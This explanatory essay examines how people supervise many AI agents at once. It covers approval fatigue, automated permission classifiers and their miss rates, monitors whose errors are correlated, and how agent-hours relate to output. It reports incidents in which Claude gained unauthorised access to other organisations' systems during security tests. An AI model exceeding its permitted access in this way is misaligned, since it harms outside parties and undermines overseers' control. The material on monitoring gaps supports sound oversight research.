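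Some interruptions don't catch a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). They also interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help to carry on alone (7%).

Agents can also direct a person's attention by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Questions matter more when several agents are running, because they save the person from searching every session for problems. But they only help with problems the agent detects. An agent that misreads its instructions and shows no doubt will carry on without asking, so the person has no prompt to check its work.

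At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Less intervention didn't prevent this improvement, but it may not have contributed to it, since the models and the product changed over the same months.

OpenAI's researchers still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. If such tasks keep needing help at that rate, a researcher who takes on twice as many at once will have to step in about twice as often. The attention required is unclear, because a one-line answer and an hour of debugging each count as one intervention.

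None of these findings isolates the effect of running agents in parallel, because Anthropic sorted its users by experience and OpenAI sorted its tasks by difficulty. Experienced users may well run more agents at once, and some may turn on auto-approval because they can't keep switching between sessions to approve commands. Experience may also lead to both habits without either causing the other. Comparing the same person's sessions on days with one agent and days with several would help separate these explanations.

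The robot research varied the number of robots directly. Crandall and Cummings found that larger teams had longer neglect and heavier losses, which is evidence that adding robots leaves less attention for each. But their simulations were short, and the robots couldn't stop to ask a question, as AI agents can.

### Where developers look

Developers may not have been giving running agents much attention in the first place. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each and sorted their supervision into four kinds:

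- setting limits and standing instructions before a task;
- working out a plan with the agent;
- watching the agent work;
- reviewing the result.

The developers rarely watched an agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning while it ran. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. They put effort into plans, partly to avoid repairs later, and they talked most about reviewing results. One developer approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while others let the agent do almost anything when they only needed a prototype.

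If people give agents attention at the start and end of a job, the time they need depends more on the number of jobs than on the number of agent-hours. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes on each plan and 15 minutes on each result, and so can handle 19 jobs in eight hours. If each job takes an agent one hour, the developer spends 25 minutes per agent-hour. If each job takes three hours, that falls to about 8 minutes, even though the developer reads every plan and result just as carefully.

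Developers running more than 19 jobs have to skip some checks, and the interviews suggest which ones they might skip. Agents produced a lot of code, and developers found it harder to understand than their own. Each time an agent fixed a fault, they felt they had to review everything again, because the fix might have changed something elsewhere. To save time, some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. These shortcuts are harder to resist with six results waiting at the end of the day than with one. Running more agents could therefore weaken the review of results, which is where people are supposed to concentrate their oversight.

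The interviews can't show whether running more agents leaves less attention for each, because Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't compare people who ran one agent with people who ran several. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when many of the most advanced agents still ran in a single thread. The researchers suspect that developers could skip watching their agents because they gave them small tasks that finished quickly, but that reason gets weaker as tasks grow.

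### Fatigue

A minute of attention may also be less effective when a person is tired. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. The user must track an agent's goal, its current state and what it has already done, while text arrives faster than anyone can read it. They also describe approval fatigue, in which people who get repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

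The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does without help, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that slow people down at important decisions and help them catch up after an absence. They also want employers to rotate supervisors and train them to notice their own fatigue.

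Approval fatigue should get worse with more agents, because the requests add up. If each agent asks for permission ten times an hour, five agents produce a request every 72 seconds on average. Someone who gives each request 30 seconds of thought will spend 25 minutes of every hour on approvals, and the requests will interrupt the other 35. People are unlikely to keep reading them closely for a whole day.

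How far this happens in practice is much less certain. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, users approve 93% of permission requests. A perfectly careful person would approve the same share if about 93% of the requests were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people click without reading. Better evidence would come from inserting a few harmful requests and recording how many of them users approve, or from checking whether people spend less time on each decision as the day goes on.

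*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiment. It cites the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues as evidence, and Passi worked on both papers, so the two aren't independent findings. The paper gives good reasons to expect fatigue, including mental fatigue from supervising several agents at once, but it doesn't show how many agents it takes to cause it.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) raise the related concern that oversight may saturate faster than people can intervene. This differs from gradual dilution because, as the earlier queueing examples showed, waits grow slowly while a reviewer has time to spare, then very quickly as that time runs out. A person might supervise four agents well and five badly, and could not predict this from the average attention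 per agent-hour.

### Dozens of agents on Fermat's Last Theorem

The clearest case of very little human attention per agent is from August 2026, when a team of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the agents worked largely autonomously for 11 days.

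Anthropic's accounts differ slightly on who supervised the agents. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes dozens of agents directed by "a researcher". Anthropic's longer technical account, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, says a small team started the run and people then occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. They wrote no mathematics, and their only Lean was the one-line statement of the theorem.

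None of the three states how many hours people spent, so the upper limit here is a rough estimate. If "dozens" means 36 agents and they ran around the clock, they ran for about 9,500 agent-hours. One researcher working ten hours a day could have given each agent-hour at most 42 seconds of attention, and a team of three about two minutes. People only commented occasionally, so the real figure was probably far lower.

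The agents did most of the checking. Before an agent worked on a statement, others usually checked that it was true as written, and this caught several false statements early. On the last day, one reviewing agent passed a false lemma because it had argued a case instead of computing it. A second agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone had built on the lemma. Prove2Me, the platform the agents worked on, also checked each proof by computer, but only one at a time, so the plan was to recompile the whole proof independently from its source once the last piece was in place.

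People still contributed at a few points. A human reviewer's remark led Claude to reread part of the finished proof and work out which of two published arguments it had followed. Minutes after Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, a team member asked in a chat whether the whole thing was now formalised, and Claude replied that the independent check was still to come. People dealt with the goal, the priorities and the result, which is where their attention should go if concentrating it works.

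It worked here largely because Lean rejects any invalid proof step, so nobody had to look for errors in 13 million lines of code. A person mainly had to get the statement of the theorem right, and that was one line long. Most software has no equivalent. A company's tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and its users may want something nobody wrote down.

Lean also checks only the proof, not whether an agent did something harmful while producing it. Anthropic dealt with that separately when it repeated the project with 1,000 agents and no researcher to steer them. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with no internet access. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. The software also sent the lead agent 19 automatic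 reminders of the time remaining, with encouragement to keep going.

That run lasted 28.7 hours. Someone who watched it from beginning to end could have given at most 3.6 seconds of attention per agent-hour. Most of the human work came earlier, when people chose the 60 statements to prove, set up the controls and supplied 47 lemmas from the first project. Because of those lemmas, the second run isn't a clean test of whether agents can do the original job without supervision. It does show that a team can reach a hard goal with almost no human attention during the run, given enough preparation and a reliable way of checking the result.

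### What automated review can replace

An automated reviewer can check every action no matter how many agents are running, which leaves the person more time for difficult cases. Cursor, which develops a coding agent, uses one for actions that its fixed rules and sandbox don't already cover. The reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it checks and sends the agent an explanation. The agent can often then find a safer way to continue. Only about 7% of chats with the reviewer turned on interrupt the user at all.

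Fewer interruptions are an improvement only if the reviewer lets few harmful actions through. Ory's *Claude Fable 5 can find your vulnerabilities. What authorizes its next move?* cites Anthropic's own test of the permission classifier in Claude Code, which missed 17% of real "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes further than it should. Ory uses the post to promote tighter controls on what agents may do, so it has a reason to stress the failures. A person approving fifty requests an hour might miss more than 17%. The comparison between the two matters for parallel work, and making it would require testing people and classifiers on the same requests.

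Adding reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss 17% of harmful actions would together miss about 3% if their errors were independent. If both are copies of one model and miss the same actions, they still miss 17%. A person is more likely than a second copy to make different mistakes, so even a small amount of human review is useful.

Automated review can also miss whole sets of transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan relied on an agentic search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while preparing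 material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read the full set and 77 years to read the flagged ones, so people could not have done this search by hand. They still had to decide which transcripts to include, and a mistake there could hide an incident from every later stage.

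An automated check therefore shouldn't count as attended time. When a person reads an agent's work, they learn what it is doing and may realise that they asked for the wrong thing. They learn neither from a classifier's approval, so if a problem reaches them later, they have to work out what happened from the beginning. If a published figure combined human and automated review, the 1,000 agents would appear to be the most closely supervised in this section, although no researcher was directing them.

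### An experiment that varies the number of agents

To find out whether running more agents weakens oversight, researchers would have to assign the number of agents each developer runs. Each developer could run one, two, four or eight agents on different days, in random order, with tasks from the same pool. Random assignment would remove the main problem with the usage data, which is that people who choose to run many agents differ from those who don't.

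The researchers would also plant faults: a wrong assumption in a plan, a permission request that goes beyond the task, an agent that has stopped making progress, and an error in finished code that the tests don't catch. They would record how many of each the developers noticed and how long it took. Screen recordings and eye tracking would estimate attended time better than typing does, and would show what the developers were looking at.

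If oversight gets diluted, developers should miss more faults of every kind as the number of agents rises. If they are concentrating their attention successfully, they should spend fewer minutes per agent-hour but still catch about as many faults in plans, permission requests and results. They might take longer to notice the agent that had stopped making progress, since that is the only fault they would have to find by checking on an agent during the run.

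Subagents and automated review need separate comparisons. Researchers could let the developers' agents start subagents on some days but not on others, while holding the number of sessions constant. They could also switch the automated reviewer on and off by day, to see whether developers use the time it saves to read results more carefully or to start more agents.

The experiment would have to be larger than the 16-person trial of ParallelPilot. To detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of faults caught, researchers would need about 290 planted faults for each number of agents, or roughly 60 developers who meet five faults each. It should also run for several full working days at each setting. A 20-minute trial is too short for anyone to get tired, and developers who expect a planted fault will at first read more carefully than they do at work.

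## Whether more agent-hours mean more work done

OpenAI reports a ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per workday, but as eWeek points out, it has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the research. The ratio may therefore not be equivalent to hiring three assistants for every researcher. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August and rose along with Codex use. The computing power available for experiments had also grown a lot, so the agents may account for only part of the increase.

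Agent-hours would work like staff hours only if each one contained a fairly steady amount of work and extra hours produced extra results roughly in proportion.

### What an agent-hour contains

Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a setting that makes Claude write up to 2.5 times as fast, at a higher price, without changing the model's abilities. If this setting shortened every agent's run by 23%, the figure calculated earlier for an average turn, the 150 agent-minutes in the worked example would fall to about 116, and the agents would still repair the same website and write the same user guide.

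Agents that share a task spend some of their time coordinating. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising a group. The overhead was 58% for agents that worked separately and had their answers pooled, 285% for agents under an orchestrator, and 515% when those agents also talked to one another. For the same performance, the groups needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent.

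Groups also repeated work. Kim and colleagues measured redundancy scores of 0.41 to 0.50, depending on how they organised the agents. They describe the score in one place as the share of subtasks that more than one agent did, and in another as the similarity of the agents' outputs, so it may not mean that nearly half the work was duplicated. Some repetition is useful because a second agent can catch the first one's mistake.

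### METR's estimate of time saved

In February 2026, METR tried to measure what people got from their agents, using the 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. For each person and day, it calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

The time spent with AI is an estimate of attended time. METR counted the 10-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if the person typed in several sessions. Suppose the person in the worked example typed both requests in 3 minutes, read session B's result for 12 minutes and then sent a reply. METR would count two windows, or 20 minutes, although the person spent only 15, and it would count one window, or 10 minutes, if the person had not replied.

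The time without AI is GPT-5's estimate of how long an experienced software engineer would need to produce the same successful output. METR told the model to leave out failed and abandoned work, trivial bugs the agent had introduced, and the effort of managing agents. On average, its estimates were within a factor of two to three of 34 estimates by METR's staff.

The time savings factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13, allowing for statistical uncertainty. These are the averages for each person, with concurrency measured only while at least one session was active:

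| Staff member | Main agents | Main agents and subagents | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 2.74 | 11.62 |
| B | 1.52 | 1.57 | 6.34 |
| C | 1.40 | 1.48 | 5.08 |
| D | 1.17 | 1.25 | 3.90 |
| E | 1.19 | 1.29 | 3.33 |
| F | 1.26 | 1.38 | 3.15 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.07 | 2.11 |

METR believes that working with several agents at once may substantially increase the time saved, but it can't establish cause from seven people. Concurrency is unlikely to fully explain the gap between A's factor and G's. A ran about 2.6 times as many agents as G. If output rose in proportion to the number of agents, matching A's number would lift G's factor from 2.11 to about 5.4, less than half of A's. A also wrote detailed plans with instructions for checking the work, which sometimes let an agent run alone for one to three hours or more. Long unattended runs raise the factor even with a single agent,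 because they add output without adding attended time.

The concurrency figures also have problems. Employee A often had more than ten terminal sessions open but averaged only 2.32 main agents. Even that average may be too high, because A sometimes used the repeating loop mentioned earlier, and METR warns that an agent in such a loop can keep running without doing any real work.

METR calls the time savings factor a soft upper bound on how much more productive people became. One reason is that people use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code changes by one staff member, work that person wouldn't have done alone made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The highest factor, 196, came from a transcript in which the user sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. GPT-5 estimated that this would take a person about 13 hours,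 which few people would spend on such a comparison.

The estimates of time without AI are also probably too long. Most of GPT-5's estimates were longer than the human ones, and METR's staff specialise in their tasks, so they would finish faster than a typical experienced engineer. GPT-5 also judged each transcript separately, so if someone gave up on one session and tried again in another, it could credit both. This error has more chances to occur when people start more sessions, which could make concurrency look more productive than it is. When METR asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made them, all gave figures lower than the study's.

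The time savings factor covers only work done with Claude Code. Someone who has a factor of 4 during four hours of coding and then spends four hours in meetings has an overall factor of 2.5.

Some other studies may understate the gain because they leave no room for parallel work. METR's own randomised trial, for example, had developers complete one task at a time. Suppose a task takes a person an hour alone, and takes an agent an hour with 20 minutes of the person's attention. A trial with one task at a time would show no gain, but someone who ran three such agents could finish three tasks in the hour. METR suggests letting participants work on several tasks at once, or giving them larger tasks to divide among agents.

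### One agent against several

METR's data can't separate the effect of extra agents from the habits of the people who use them, but controlled experiments can. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, and gave single agents and groups the same total number of reasoning steps. The table shows how the groups' success rates compared with a single agent's:

| Kind of task | Best group | Worst group |
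|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on websites | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +5.6% | −11% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In the financial tasks, separate agents could study a company's filings, its news coverage and its operations, and an orchestrator could combine their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, almost every step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The group assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

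Across all the tasks, groups did 0.3% worse on average than a single agent. They tended to do worse when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per combination, so their smaller differences could be due to chance.

Splitting up a question can also lose information. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave models questions that require several linked facts and limited the total tokens they could use for reasoning. With 1,000 tokens, single agents answered 41.8% correctly on average, and groups working on parts of the question in parallel answered 36.9%. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were 42.6% and 39.9%.

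Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a group pass on. If the agents produce M from C alone, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The argument assumes that the single agent makes good use of everything it can see. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a group working in sequence did better than a single agent. The argument also doesn't cover agents that fetch new information, as the financial agents did.

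The most detailed comparison for coding is a newer paper, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026). In it, Codex built whole programs, either as a single agent or as a main agent that could start subagents. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. A single agent did as well or better for the same money.

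With GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of tasks, for example, working with or without subagents took about 40 minutes. Using subagents raised the cost per task from $5.69 to $18.32 and the share of tests passed from 76.2% to 77.4%. If cost is a rough guide to running time, agent-hours more than tripled while the pass rate rose by about one percentage point.

Subagents helped more on hard tasks, partly because the single agent stopped checking its work too soon. On a task called atlas, the agent passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. One extra sentence telling the single agent to study how the original program behaved before writing its own version raised its score to 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added 2 points.

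Very long runs gave a more mixed result. On one task, the group overtook the single agent even at equal cost, and its code was better organised, split into 22 files, while the single agent had put all 7,728 lines in one. On another, the group finished well behind, partly because its main agent added a check that rejected valid programs, then tested the change 27 times without using an input that would reveal the fault. These runs covered only three chosen tasks, so they give little indication of how often either result would occur.

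How the orchestrator divides the work also matters. In *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), giving different files to different agents took 806 seconds, compared with 800 for working in sequence, and cost 44% more. The agents wrote parts that didn't fit together and had to redo them. On another set of projects, a method that took account of how closely the files depended on each other cut the time by 52% and the cost by 35%, and raised the share of tests passed from 20.1% to 34.1%.

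People who start separate sessions on the same program can run into similar trouble. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared a single Claude agent given two requests that affected the same code with two agents working in parallel on one request each. When the requests called for incompatible edits, the single agent succeeded 62% of the time and the two agents 16%. When the two pieces of work had to fit together, the single agent succeeded 86% of the time and the two agents 57%. Letting the agents send messages used more tokens and recovered only a little of the loss, partly because agents read the messages too late or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

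Mediratta and colleagues chose requests that would interact, so most pairs of sessions should do better. Sessions A and B in the worked example deal with different programs, so they can't conflict in this way. When two sessions do conflict, the total still includes every hour they ran, even if someone has to throw away half the code.

### From code to finished software

Agents can also produce good code faster than people can use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents increased the number of commits, which are saved sets of code changes, by 180%, but increased the number of projects by only 50% and releases by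 30%.

The 180% and the 30% don't cover quite the same tools. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose 140%. That is the fairer figure to compare with the 30%, and the gap is still large.

Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the work that people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

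output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of AI-written code, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

Users didn't seem to benefit much from the extra software either. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The data leave out most software that companies write for their own use, where agents may have helped more.

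### 10,000 agents on one theorem

A large number of agent-hours can be worthwhile even when most of them produce nothing useful. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by proving that the equations for the motion of a fluid can lead to infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth.

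The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started, so the group used at most about 880,000 agent-hours. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through. The 880,000 hours don't include other groups' work on Navier–Stokes or the 17 hours that GPT-6 Astra took afterward to put the proof into Lean and check it.

Proving any one of four statements, labelled A to D, would settle the problem. OpenAI assigned A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The published proof establishes C and D, which means that many of the agents were working on statements it does not establish. Nobody knew in advance which groups would succeed, so it was reasonable to spend hours on A and B even if that work contributed nothing to the proof.

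The value of such a search depends on the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If each of N independent attempts has a probability p of success, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the answer. A hundred attempts together then have a 2% chance, and 10,000 have an 86% chance. The search is worth running if that chance multiplied by the value of the answer exceeds the total cost, even though nearly all the attempts will fail. Another 10,000 attempts would double the cost and raise the chance only to 98%.

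Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. METR's review of ways to measure agents' ability cites research by Brown and colleagues, who found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts increased ten-thousandfold. But without an automatic way to check answers, common methods of choosing among them stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Mathematics suits large searches because a proof can be much easier to check than to find.

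The formula is only a rough guide because OpenAI's agents were not fully independent, and a failed attempt could still help another succeed. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. OpenAI also gave them a solution to a related problem on the Euler equations, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours.

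OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at the same rate. A company with a slow website has no reason to spend that much on fixing it, however many agents it could start.

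OpenAI chose how many agents to assign to Navier–Stokes, and using twice as many could have doubled the total of 880,000 agent-hours for the same proof. The total therefore doesn't show that the agents did as much as 440 mathematicians would in a year, at 2,000 working hours each. Nor does it show that Navier–Stokes required 176 times as much mathematical work as the Euler result, which took at most about 5,000 agent-hours.

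METR's review describes a better way to compare agents with people, called human-equivalent expenditure. It asks how much time or money a person would need to reach the same score as the agent:

human-equivalent expenditure = s_H⁻¹(s_A(x))

Here s_A(x) is the score an agent achieves by spending x, and s_H⁻¹ gives what a person would have to spend to match that score. If a person would need six hours to match both results in the worked example, the human equivalent is six hours, although the agents ran for 2.5 agent-hours. If session A had used eight subagents and produced the same result, the total would have risen to about 3.8 agent-hours, but the human equivalent would still be six hours.

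For Navier–Stokes, nobody can fill in the human time in the formula, because the question had been open for roughly 90 years and there is no record of how long a person takes to answer it.
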